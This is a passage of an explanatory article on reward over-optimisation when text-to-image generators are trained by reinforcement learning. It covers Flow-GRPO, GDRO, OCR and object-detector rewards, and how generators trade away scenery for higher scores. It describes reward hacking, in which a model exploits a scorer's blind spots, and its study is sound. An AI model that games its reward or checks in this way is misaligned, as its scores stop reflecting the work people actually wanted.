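# Lost detail and oversized subjects in image generators trained on a score

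## How image generators are trained on a score, and what the scores check

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures. The resulting base model can draw almost anything, but it makes familiar mistakes, such as misspelling the word on a sign, drawing four trains when the prompt mentions two, or painting the dog in the colour meant for the table. Many developers now add another stage of training to reduce these mistakes. An automatic scorer gives each generated picture a number, the reward, and reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts instead of example answers) adjusts the generator to raise that number. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on one family of these methods since mid-2025.

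Training raises the score, but sometimes the pictures get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. The background empties, fur and brickwork turn into flat colour, or lettering grows until there is no room for the scene around it. Researchers have documented this mostly in open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from Stability AI, FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, and Janus-Pro from DeepSeek.

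### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev are flow-matching models, while Janus-Pro builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), a guide to the field, describes flow matching as the problem of how to move samples so that a simple distribution, here pure random noise, gradually becomes the distribution of real pictures. The network takes a half-noisy picture x, a time t between 0 and 1 and a prompt c, and predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which every value in the picture should change.

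Training data for this are cheap to make. Take a real picture x_1 and a sheet of noise x_0, and mix them in the proportion t:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

The straight path from the noise to the picture has velocity x_1 − x_0, and the network learns to predict that difference from the mixture alone. Many different pictures could produce the same noisy mixture, so the best prediction is an average over them. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the learned velocity as pointing towards the average of all the clean images consistent with the noisy one.

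To generate, the program draws fresh noise, computes the velocity, moves a short way along it and repeats:

x_next = x_t + Δt · v(x_t, t, c)

Each step leaves the picture slightly less noisy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, used 28 steps per picture when they evaluated FLUX.1-dev. The early steps, when the picture is still almost all noise, settle the layout, and the late steps fill in fine detail.

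The generator makes no random choices after the initial noise is drawn, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. This makes reinforcement learning difficult to apply. Reinforcement learning works by making the choices that led to good scores more probable, so it needs a generator that makes random choices with known probabilities.

### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO, a method from 2025, got round this. It adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was first used on language models, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as the baseline for newer methods. The *Flow-GRPO* documentation page for the training software verl-omni explains that the method adds a little noise at selected denoising steps and adjusts the movement to compensate, so that at every time t the overall spread of half-finished pictures is the same as it would be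 without the added noise. Each selected step is then a random draw from a bell curve centred on the point the network's prediction leads to, and a short formula gives the probability of the step actually taken.

A round of training starts with a batch of prompts. In verl-omni's reference script, which trains Alibaba's Qwen-Image to render text, the batch holds 32 prompts and the generator draws 16 pictures for each, 512 in all. The scorer gives every finished picture i a reward r_i. Then comes the comparison within each group of G pictures that share a prompt, which yields the advantage:

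A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

An advantage above zero means that the picture scored higher than the average for its group. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale. Because the group's own scores provide the baseline, the developers don't need a second network to predict what score a prompt should get.

The update uses a ratio ρ for each of these randomised steps of each picture: the probability of that step under the weights as they now stand, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the picture. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

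J(θ) = average over pictures i and steps t of min( ρ_it · A_i , clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_base)

Training aims to make steps that led to above-average pictures more probable and steps that led to below-average ones less probable, within two limits. One limit, clipping, applies to each round of training. It removes any benefit from raising a well-scored step's probability above 1 + ε times its value before the round, or from lowering a badly scored step's probability below 1 − ε times that value.

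The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Since both models draw their steps from bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared distance between their predicted velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the step. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

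Clipping compares the generator only with its own recent state, so many small permitted changes can still add up to a large one. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that in practice clipping also acts unevenly across denoising steps. The KL penalty measures the total distance from the base model, but it is an optional setting in verl-omni. It also penalizes every kind of departure, including both a corrected spelling and a vanished background, and the formula has no term that gives the lost background more weight.

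How the reward is shared among steps also matters for lost detail. Flow-GRPO rewards only the finished picture and applies the resulting advantage unchanged to every step that produced it. Liu and colleagues criticise this for giving the steps that set the global structure the same weight as the steps that refine detail. If a picture passes because it contains a recognisable bear, the late steps are reinforced exactly as much as the early steps that put the bear there, even if the late steps drew no fur.

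### What the scores check

The rewards for the two tasks that recur throughout this literature, correct objects and correct lettering, come from applying a rule to the output of a recognition program. According to verl-omni's summary, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on objects and from 59% to 92% on lettering, so a model can learn to satisfy these rules.

The object task comes from *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark designed for comparing generators. Its 553 prompts are short templates, such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", filled in from lists of 80 everyday objects, eleven basic colours, the numbers two to four and four relative positions. An object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises, processes the picture and keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 when the prompt is about counting.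 To check position, GENEVAL compares the centres of the boxes. To check colour, it crops the picture to the object, replaces the remaining background with solid grey and passes the result to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases. The score is 1 if everything in the prompt is there and 0 otherwise. For a prompt that only names two objects, the score depends only on whether the detector finds both.

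This design was sensible for its purpose. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 pictures and found that the verdict agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The pictures came from two generators not trained on the score and from a search of existing web images. The study shows that a pass usually means a correct picture for pictures like these, but it did not test whether this still holds after a generator has been trained for thousands of updates to get a pass.

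An all-or-nothing verdict also gives little guidance on hard prompts, where every picture in the group may fail. The training version therefore grants partial credit. For counting,

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects detected and N_ref the number requested. Given the prompt "a photo of two trains", a picture with two trains earns 1 and a picture with one or three earns 0.5. *SuperFlow* (2025) uses the same formula. With colours and positions, a picture earns part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is right as well.

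The text task uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads lettering in an image. The reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the length of the requested text. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn what the software read into the requested text. If the requested text is "speed" and the software reads "sped", one insertion corrects it, so the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Researchers still measure lettering this way. *CANDOR* (2026), for example, applies the formula to 1,018 test prompts with the open-source reader PaddleOCR.

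Unlike the object templates, the text prompts describe whole scenes. One example from Wang and colleagues describes a sleek modern car on a city street, with a sign on its side, and the urban nightlife. The formula checks only the five letters of the word "speed", so the car could disappear without lowering the score as long as the letters stayed legible.

Scenery can even lower the score. Suppose the program compares all the text it reads in an image with the requested string. A legible number plate, AB12, then adds four characters to delete, and the reward for a perfectly spelled sign drops to 0.2. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a recent image model, avoids this by giving the full mark whenever the requested string occurs inside any piece of text the program finds. This removes the penalty for scenery but still gives no reward for it.

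The other scorers in common use are neural networks that rate the picture as a whole. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types. A preference scorer, such as HPS, PickScore or ImageReward, is trained on people's choices between pictures and predicts how much people would like a new one. A vision-language scorer, such as UnifiedReward, is a language model that also takes images as input. It rates a picture against its prompt, and some versions give separate marks for alignment, coherence and style.

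Developers combine these scores. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) reports training on HPSv2, UnifiedReward, an edit-distance text reward and Flow-GRPO's object reward. But even when a training run uses several rewards, each picture may be scored on only one. *Mage-Flow* sends each prompt to one evaluator, and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) likewise scores its text prompts on text and its aesthetic prompts on human preference. In both cases, a picture of a shop sign is scored only on its lettering.

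### Four pictures of a wine glass and a bear

"A photo of a wine glass and a bear" is one of the object prompts in Wang and colleagues' examples. Imagine a group of four pictures for it:

- a bear in a clearing at dusk, every hair visible, with a glass on a mossy stump;
- a bear beside a table, competently drawn, in front of a plain wall;
- a flat brown silhouette and the outline of a glass, on white;
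- a crowded tavern with a magnificent bear whose paw covers most of the glass.

The detector finds both objects in the first three pictures but misses the glass in the tavern picture, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. For right-or-wrong rewards with k passes in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this expression with the size of the learning signal. Here the standard deviation is √3/4, or about 0.433. Each passing picture gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and the tavern picture gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73.

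The clearing and the silhouette receive the same +0.58. Partial credit would not separate them either. If the tavern earned 0.5 for its bear, the mean would rise, and each score's distance from the mean would shrink by the same factor as the spread, so all four advantages would stay the same.

Now suppose that all four pictures pass. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the reward. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, such a group contributes no gradient whatever its absolute reward. This is true whether the four pictures are silhouettes on white or finished paintings. Only the KL penalty, if the developers have switched it on, still pulls the generator towards what the base model would have drawn.

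Each failure also counts for more as failures become rarer. Wang and colleagues used groups of 24 pictures per prompt for Flow-GRPO. If one picture in such a group fails, it gets −4.80 and each passing picture gets about +0.21, though training software can cap these values. So late in a run, much of the pressure on the generator comes from what the few failing pictures happened to look like.

The following example applies the formula to invented numbers and is not an experimental finding. Suppose half the pictures for a prompt are detailed and half are flat. The detailed ones pass the check 90% of the time and the flat ones 98%, because objects in a busy scene occasionally cover the glass. The overall pass rate is 94%, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the average advantage is −0.17 for a detailed picture and +0.17 for a flat one. Training shifts the generator towards flat pictures,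 although detail is not part of any rule and 90% of detailed pictures get full marks. As flat pictures become more common, the disadvantage of detailed ones grows. Once nine pictures in ten are flat, if the two pass rates have not changed, a detailed picture's average advantage is about −0.44, because the other pictures now pass more often and scores within the group vary less.

The argument holds only if the detailed pictures fail more often, which is an empirical question. Ghosh and colleagues list overlapping objects of the same kind among the cases their detector handles badly, which is consistent with this. They also list simple artistic renderings such as clip art, which were absent from the detector's training data and which it classified less accurately. This bias works in the opposite direction, since a reward with this bias alone would favour the more photographic picture.

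Detail could disappear without any such bias. The updates that make the bear easier to recognise also change weights used to draw the forest behind it, and if the forest loses detail as a result, the picture's reward doesn't fall. If detail is lost only as a side effect, a modest KL penalty should be enough to keep the forest. The first explanation doesn't predict this, because in it training works against detail.

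### Over-optimisation and its two symptoms

Reward over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward means a better picture. Many papers call it reward hacking, which Hong and colleagues define as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. The terms "proxy score" and "gold score" come from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" scorer in place of human judgement and trained a model on smaller proxy scorers that imitated it. The gold score rose at first, then fell as training continued.

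The definition implies that a rising reward is harmless, and even desirable, for part of the run, and that researchers need another measure to tell when that part has ended. Gao and colleagues had a gold score because they had declared one scorer to be the truth. For pictures, researchers must use people or a second automatic scorer that training has not targeted, such as UnifiedReward. A second scorer is still a proxy and has its own blind spots.

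Two symptoms of over-optimisation affect what appears in the image. In detail loss, the trained model leaves out background, secondary objects, texture or shading that the base model would have drawn. This has to be judged against the base model, because a sparse picture may be what the prompt calls for. An over-dominant subject is an object or piece of lettering so large that it crowds out the rest of the scene.

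Lost detail and oversized subjects often occur together, because a sign that fills the whole picture leaves no room for the street. But either can occur alone. The silhouette on white has lost nearly everything except its two objects, which may be of ordinary size. A billboard that fills the frame may still have finely rendered rust and peeling paint. Measuring how much of the picture the lettering covers would therefore detect the problem with the billboard but miss the one with the silhouette.

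## A text-reading reward makes the lettering fill the picture

Wang and colleagues provide the fullest record of lettering crowding out a scene. They trained FLUX.1-dev to render text, comparing Flow-GRPO with their own method, group-level direct reward optimization (GDRO), and their paper shows pictures from the base model beside pictures from both trained versions. They used 19,653 prompts for training and 1,024 for testing. Each prompt describes a scene that includes some words, such as a zoo's penguin exhibit with a sign against flash photography, playful penguins and curious visitors. Every model started from the same random noise for each test prompt, which makes it easier to see what training changed.

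Before training, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.58 out of 1 on the edit-distance reward. Training with Flow-GRPO raised this to 0.87 after 160 steps and 0.95 after 400. Wang and colleagues examined the copies of the model (checkpoints) saved at those two steps.

### Correct lettering that scored half marks

For one prompt, the base model drew slanted words and got them wrong. The model trained with GDRO kept the slant but got the words right, at least to a human eye. Its picture scored 0.50 because the OCR program couldn't read the slanted words properly. The model trained with Flow-GRPO straightened the words and enlarged them until they dominated the picture. That picture scored 1.0, although it had lost detail and no longer matched the rest of the prompt.

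Size and angle aren't in the reward formula, but they affect the score because the OCR program makes more mistakes at some sizes and angles than at others, and the formula counts those mistakes as the generator's. If the two trained models' pictures formed a training group, the mean reward would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.25. The slanted picture would get an advantage of −1 and the enlarged one +1, so training would make correct, slanted lettering less probable.

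This example suggests that detail can lower a picture's score as well as go unrewarded. The slanted picture lost marks for how its words were placed in the scene, although they were correct. Many of the test prompts call for such lettering. One asks for words embroidered on a superhero's cape billowing in the wind, another for a phrase on the tape wound around a tennis racket. To draw these faithfully, a generator has to bend the letters or make them small. If the OCR program then misreads them, a flat sign facing the viewer is a safer way to get the reward.

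Wang and colleagues chose this one example to make the point, so it doesn't show how often the OCR program marks down lettering that people can read. Their human study gives a better idea.

### From 0.87 to 0.95

The damage was already visible at a score of 0.87. Asked for a map with words on it, the Flow-GRPO model drew a giant banner with none of the map's features. Wang and colleagues describe other examples at this score in which the lettering is larger, bolder and straighter than the base model's, and other elements of the scene are missing. At 0.95 the letters were even larger and the loss of detail was severe. DanceGRPO, a closely related training method, produced similar pictures, so the problem isn't unique to Flow-GRPO.

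To find out whether people saw the same thing, Wang and colleagues showed 21 participants 20 sets of four pictures. Each set had one picture from the base model, one from GDRO at 0.87 and one from each Flow-GRPO checkpoint. Participants picked a winner for text accuracy, for match to the prompt and for general quality, or declared a tie among the three trained models, giving 420 votes on each question. The table compares the votes with UnifiedReward's ratings of the same models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

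| Model and text score | Text accuracy, votes | Match to prompt, votes | General quality, votes | Alignment rating | Style rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| GDRO, 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Tie among trained models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% | – | – |

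The base model won almost no votes for text accuracy, so training had improved the lettering. But 82.6% of the votes were ties, so people could seldom tell the three trained models apart, although one scored 0.95 and the others 0.87. Most of that difference in score seems to reflect how easily the OCR program could read the words. The extra 240 steps of Flow-GRPO brought little improvement that people could see in the text, while Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell from 17.9% to 8.1%.

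Because each vote went to a single winner, the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints may have split votes between them. Together they took 26% of the quality votes, still less than the base model or GDRO took alone. The 420 votes also cover only 20 prompts, so a few striking pictures could have moved the percentages by several points. The gap between 33% and 8% is probably too wide to explain that way, but I wouldn't conclude anything from the gap between GDRO and the base model.

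UnifiedReward's alignment rating, which is meant to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, first rose from 3.26 to 3.29 and then fell to 3.12. Wang and colleagues explain that correcting the requested words improves the match at first, because they are part of the prompt, but later the model leaves out so much else that the match gets worse. Human participants favored the base model before the rating fell. At 0.87, they chose Flow-GRPO's picture as the best match 16.9% of the time and the base model's 26.7%, while UnifiedReward rated Flow-GRPO slightly higher. A developer who waited for the alignment rating to drop would have stopped too late by the participants' standard. The style rating fell from the start and would have been an earlier warning.

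### The lettering grows as training continues

*GRPO-Guard* includes a series of pictures from successive points in text-rendering training, in which the lettering takes up more and more of the frame. Over-optimisation sets in around the middle of training. By the end, the words are correct, but the pictures have little scenery or variety and no longer fit their prompts. The series fits a gradual process better than a sudden breakdown, a distinction that two checkpoints can't show, but it comes without a measurement of the area the letters cover.

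The same paper's scores suggest that the harm can spread beyond pictures with lettering. After 480 steps of Flow-GRPO on the text reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's text score had risen from 0.58 to 0.94. On a general set of prompts, separate from the text-rendering test, its UnifiedReward score fell from 3.31 to 3.07 and its ImageReward score from 1.06 to 0.82. Its GenEval score, which measures how well it draws requested objects, fell from 0.63 to 0.52. FLUX.1-dev declined less under DanceGRPO. Its text score rose from 0.60 to 0.90, its GenEval score stayed at 0.63, and an average of three gold scores fell by only 4%. None of these runs used a KL penalty.

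### How GDRO kept more of the scene

Unlike Flow-GRPO, GDRO trains offline on pictures generated beforehand. Wang and colleagues had the base model draw 16 pictures for each training prompt, 314,448 in all, and scored them with the OCR program. They then trained the model on groups of six pictures that shared a prompt.

The rewards in a group first become a set of target weights, which add up to 1:

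q_i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

With the temperature τ at 0.05, small differences in reward produce large differences in weight. A picture that scores 1.0 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.8.

Next, GDRO needs a measure of how far the model being trained has come to favour each picture. The program mixes the picture with noise, as in ordinary flow-matching training, and asks both the current model and the base model to predict the velocity. The implicit reward compares their errors, measured against the true velocity v:

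s_i = −β · ( ‖v − v_θ‖² − ‖v − v_base‖² )

If the current model predicts the velocity better than the base model does, s_i is positive, and the model has become more likely to draw such a picture. Because this works at any noise level, GDRO doesn't have to generate a picture from scratch or add randomness to the denoising steps. The coefficient β also controls how strongly GDRO holds the model to the base model.

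The same exponential formula, without τ, turns the implicit rewards into weights p_i. Training then reduces the mismatch between the two sets of weights:

L_top = −Σ_i q_i · log p_i

This covers only which picture should come first. GDRO then sets the top picture aside and repeats the calculation for the rest until two pictures remain. Adding up the results gives a loss for the whole ranking.

The ranking loss has a weakness. If every s_i falls by the same amount, the weights p_i don't change. The model can therefore lower the loss while getting worse at every picture in the group, provided it gets worse fastest at the low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues saw this happen. The text score rose, but the likelihood of even the best picture fell, and image quality suffered. They added a second term to stabilise the top picture:

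L = L_ranking + γ · ‖v − v_θ‖², with the second term applied only to the top picture

The added term keeps training the model on the best picture in each group, using the ordinary flow-matching loss. Without it, the pictures deteriorated despite high scores.

GDRO reached a score of 0.87 after 300 steps and kept most of the scenery. It took 29.6 GPU hours, while Flow-GRPO took 59.7 to reach the same score. Without a comparison at equal scores, GDRO's pictures might look better only because it had trained less far. GDRO's style rating of 3.24 was close to the base model's 3.26, and participants chose its pictures for quality about as often as the base model's.

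GDRO's use of offline pictures may explain part of this, although Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. The OCR program has the same bias under both methods, but GDRO trains only on pictures that the base model drew, most of which presumably have ordinary-sized lettering and a scene around it. Under Flow-GRPO, once the model has learned to draw larger letters, it also draws the next round of pictures, and those with the largest letters can again score highest. Wang and colleagues list the lack of fresh exploration as a limitation of GDRO, but with this reward it may also protect against oversized lettering.

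How much of GDRO's advantage over Flow-GRPO comes from the method itself also depends on whether the Flow-GRPO runs used a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues give the group size, batch size and learning rate for those runs, but not whether they used the penalty or how strong it was. The original Flow-GRPO paper sets the coefficient at 0.04 for text rendering. GDRO has a restraint built into its implicit reward, so it may have been compared with a method that had none. The comparison therefore can't establish that GDRO preserves more detail than Flow-GRPO with a well-chosen penalty.

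GDRO can fail too. With β at 6 instead of 12, the text score reached 0.85 after about 100 steps and the words still looked right, but the pictures had stripes across them and their quality had collapsed. Even with β at 12, a score combining text accuracy with UnifiedReward's ratings did not keep rising throughout training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent all over-optimisation. The human study and the ratings cover GDRO only at 0.87, so they do not show what its pictures would look like at 0.95.

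### A reward that multiplied small letters

An OCR reward doesn't always make letters larger. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024) tried to transfer the lettering style of a film poster to another script. Their system drew one character at a time, and its reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to the intended character. The generator learned to fill the picture with several small copies of the same letter.

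Choi and colleagues multiplied the reward by e^−(n−1), where n is the number of characters the OCR model detected. The reward stays the same for a single letter, but drops to 37% of its original value for two copies and 14% for three.

The edit-distance reward already discourages repeating the word. If the requested word is "speed" and the program reads "speedspeed", five characters have to be deleted to match, and the reward is zero. Enlarging the word doesn't lower the reward. A rule like Mage-Flow's, which gives full marks whenever the requested string appears somewhere in the text, would remove the penalty for repetition.

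Whether the lettering grows or shrinks depends on which letters the OCR model reads well, as well as on what the formula penalises. When Choi and colleagues tested their system, they shrank each picture to 25 by 25 pixels because the OCR models they used could not interpret larger characters. If the model that supplied the reward had the same difficulty, that would help explain why the letters got smaller. The OCR model that Wang and colleagues used read large upright letters most easily.

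### Malformed letters that pass

The OCR program was too strict with the slanted text, but it can also be too lenient. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which OCR programs and vision-language models miss malformed lettering. They use learned language patterns to guess the intended word, so they may read a letter with a missing stroke as the correct letter. They may also skip a blurred or distorted patch. Both errors can reduce the edit distance and inflate the reward. For example, if a picture has an illegible scrawl beneath a perfect "speed" and the program skips the scrawl, the reward is 1.0.

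To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues asked models to mark malformed characters in pictures of text. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses faults or reports false ones. On English text, three OCR programs scored 0.000, GPT-5 scored 0.170, and two recognisers that Zhu and colleagues had trained for the task scored 0.862 and 0.870. An ordinary OCR program returns a string of characters and has no symbol for a badly drawn one, which helps explain the zeros and also limits any reward calculated from that string.

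Their replacement reward, TextPecker, gives half its weight to the wording and half to the shape of the letters. The wording score matches words individually, so their order doesn't matter, and penalises missing and extra words. The shape score is

S = 1 − 5 · N_bad / N_all, with a minimum of 0

where N_bad is the number of malformed characters and N_all the number of characters in the picture. One bad character in twenty costs a quarter of the shape score, and one in five costs all of it.

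FLUX.1-dev's wording score rose from 0.336 to 0.602 with an OCR reward and to 0.719 with TextPecker, on English prompts that Zhu and colleagues assembled from several benchmarks. Its shape score rose from 0.672 to 0.976 with the OCR reward and to 0.988 with TextPecker. TextPecker also produced these scores, which favours the model trained on it. Even by this measure, the OCR reward removed most of the malformed letters. The OCR reward does not assess letter shapes, but the resulting fault in these runs was small, and much smaller than the loss of scenery that Wang and colleagues found.

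A more accurate text-reading reward doesn't protect the rest of the image either. Zhu and colleagues write that training on text rewards alone inevitably harms the model's aesthetics and image quality, and in further experiments they added rewards for both. Their original runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev already had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, so by their account a penalty of that strength didn't fully prevent the harm. They don't report how much harm there was.

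*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of OCR rewards, arguing that edit distance misses failures in the overall structure of the text and that OCR programs can't judge deformed letters. It replaces the single score with eight yes-or-no questions for a vision-language model. Two cover the lettering as a whole, asking whether readable text is absent and whether any characters are badly misshapen. Three ask about missing, extra or substituted words, and three ask the same about characters. The reward is the share of questions that turn up no defect. A sign that reads "sped" instead of "speed" has only one fault, a missing character, so it earns 7/8.

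None of the eight questions covers the size of the lettering or whether the rest of the scene is present. Yet general quality hardly changed when Cui and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with this reward. The ImageReward score fell from 0.744 to 0.724, while the score from HPSv3, a newer preference scorer, rose from 11.84 to 11.88. Participants in a user study also preferred the trained model to the base model, both for the text and for how well it fitted into the picture.

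Text accuracy also improved only slightly. On TextAlign's own test prompts, the edit-distance score rose from 0.577 to 0.608, whereas Flow-GRPO took the same base model from 0.58 to 0.87 and then 0.95 on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the TextAlign model may have kept the scenery in its pictures because training changed it so little. To separate the effect of the reward from that of light training, someone would have to train TextAlign further, until its text gains matched Flow-GRPO's, and then look at the pictures.

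## An object-checking reward gives correct objects in flat, empty pictures

When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval's object task, which rewards drawing the right objects, the backgrounds emptied and the pictures ended up close to flat drawings. The cause is less obvious than with a reward based on an OCR program, which favors enlarged lettering because the program reads large, upright letters best.

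### What a picture needs in order to pass

GenEval checks that the image contains the requested objects, with whatever number, colours and positions the prompt specifies. Its detector is Mask2Former, a model trained on everyday photographs. For each object, it returns a box and a mask that marks the object's pixels.

For prompts about position, comparing the centres of the boxes isn't quite enough. Ghosh and colleagues found that generators often draw two objects merged or overlapping, and that people don't see such objects as being to the left or right of each other. They therefore required a gap between the centres of the boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if

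x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is its width. In a picture 512 pixels wide, two objects that each measure 200 pixels across need centres more than 40 pixels apart. This is the only rule in which an object's size appears, and it doesn't test whether the size is plausible. A wine glass as tall as the bear beside it passes.

Ghosh and colleagues added the cropping and the grey background to the colour check because other things in the picture caused CLIP to make mistakes. They measured the check's agreement with human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On prompts with two coloured objects, agreement was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole picture and 0.49 when it was given only the cut-out object.

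Some scenery still gets through because the mask sometimes includes holes in an object, and whatever shows through them can mislead CLIP about the colour. A plain background presumably causes fewer of these errors, which would give it a small advantage in training, but testing that was outside the scope of the benchmark study.

No step checks the picture's background, surface texture, lighting or realism. Ghosh and colleagues asked their annotators to rate how realistic each object looked, from 1 to 3, but the score doesn't use those ratings. They also point out that the detector can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands. *DynEval* (2026) proposes a newer evaluation method that rates image quality together with prompt match, so that it can separate pictures that are about equally correct but look very different. According to *EPIC* (2026), the benchmark's fixed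 detector can also fail to recognise what recent generators draw.

### From 0.62 to 0.89

Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 object prompts and tested on 2,212. The table gives GenEval scores and UnifiedReward ratings for the base model and four trained versions.

| Model | GenEval score | Alignment | Coherence | Style | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 | – |
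| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.85 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 68 |
| DanceGRPO, 800 steps | 0.85 | 3.43 | 3.54 | 3.12 | 295 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 250 |
| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 340 |

At a score of 0.85, Flow-GRPO's pictures had lost almost all their detail. Wang and colleagues describe the pictures at 0.89 as almost flat drawings. Their further examples at matched scores show plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion, so a subject can become oversized even in a picture without lettering. They also compare detailed and flat pictures that both earned full marks, which shows that the score doesn't measure the difference.

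It is slightly surprising that the generator ends up making flat drawings, since the detector is weak on clip art. Training keeps the kinds of drawing that the detector recognises, so the detector's average accuracy on clip art is a poor guide to how well it recognises the generator's drawings after hundreds of updates.

Between the base model and the last checkpoint, coherence fell by 0.11 points and style by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Those drops are small for pictures that have lost nearly all their detail, so the ratings are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. The human participants in Wang and colleagues' study judged only the text-rendering models, so the evidence of damage on the object task comes only from the published pictures and one automatic scorer.

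Similar results from other models and methods strengthen that case. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with a different object detector as the reward and also got simpler scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism. White backgrounds have also appeared with DiffusionNFT, a training method that doesn't rely on Flow-GRPO's randomised steps. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats them as a sign of reward hacking.

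At the same score of 0.85, GDRO lost less image quality than Flow-GRPO. Its coherence rating fell by about half as much, and its style rating by about 60% as much. But its style rating fell more on the object task (0.07 points) than on the text task (0.02).

One likely reason is that correcting objects requires a bigger change to the picture. Fixing a misspelled sign takes a few new strokes, while adding a missing train or moving a dog to the other side of the table takes a new layout. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for why GDRO worked best on objects when it was less tightly constrained to the base model. A β of 6 gave better results than 12, the reverse of what happened on text, though 4 led to collapse. Loosening the constraint so that objects can move also lets the background drift more.

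### Why the match to the prompt improved

UnifiedReward's alignment rating rose throughout Flow-GRPO's object training, from 3.30 to 3.44 and then 3.45, even as the pictures lost detail. During training on the text reward, the rating eventually fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts.

One of their text prompts describes a dimly lit antique shop where a vintage sign hangs above a cluttered shelf of old CDs, VHS tapes and retro toys. If the sign crowds out the shelf, the picture no longer matches the prompt. An object prompt such as "a photo of two trains" doesn't describe any surroundings, so a picture with two trains matches it whether they stand in a snowbound station or on a blank page.

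The increase in the alignment rating was accurate, since more of the pictures had the correct objects. But the rating can't serve as a gold score for this task, because comparing a picture with its prompt reveals lost detail only when the prompt describes the scene fully. Wang and colleagues therefore left alignment out when they combined the GenEval score with UnifiedReward's ratings to correct for hacking.

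Their explanation leaves out the fact that every prompt begins with "a photo of". A strict judge of how well the picture matches the prompt would have marked a flat drawing down for not being a photo. Either UnifiedReward gives the phrase little weight or the better objects more than made up for the wrong medium. The ratings are averages, so we can't tell which from them.

An empty background can be a fault even when nobody requested a full one, because people who type a short prompt usually leave the rest of the scene to the generator, and the base model supplied one. Someone making flash cards might prefer the blank page. The style and coherence ratings, which don't depend on the prompt listing any scenery, also fell. The object prompts don't test whether the trained generator would still draw a station if the prompt mentioned it.

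### Exactly two trains

GenEval's rule became stricter when it was used as a reward. Zhang and Liu (2026) compared the original and reward versions in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public Flow-GRPO checkpoints trained from it. They generated 32 pictures for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and scored every picture under both rules.

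The benchmark's official rule accepts a picture that contains at least the requested number of each object. Only counting prompts also set an upper limit. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of "a photo of a book and a laptop", which a picture with three books and two laptops satisfies. The training reward gives full marks only for exactly one of each. It averages the counting credits for the two objects, and a credit can be negative:

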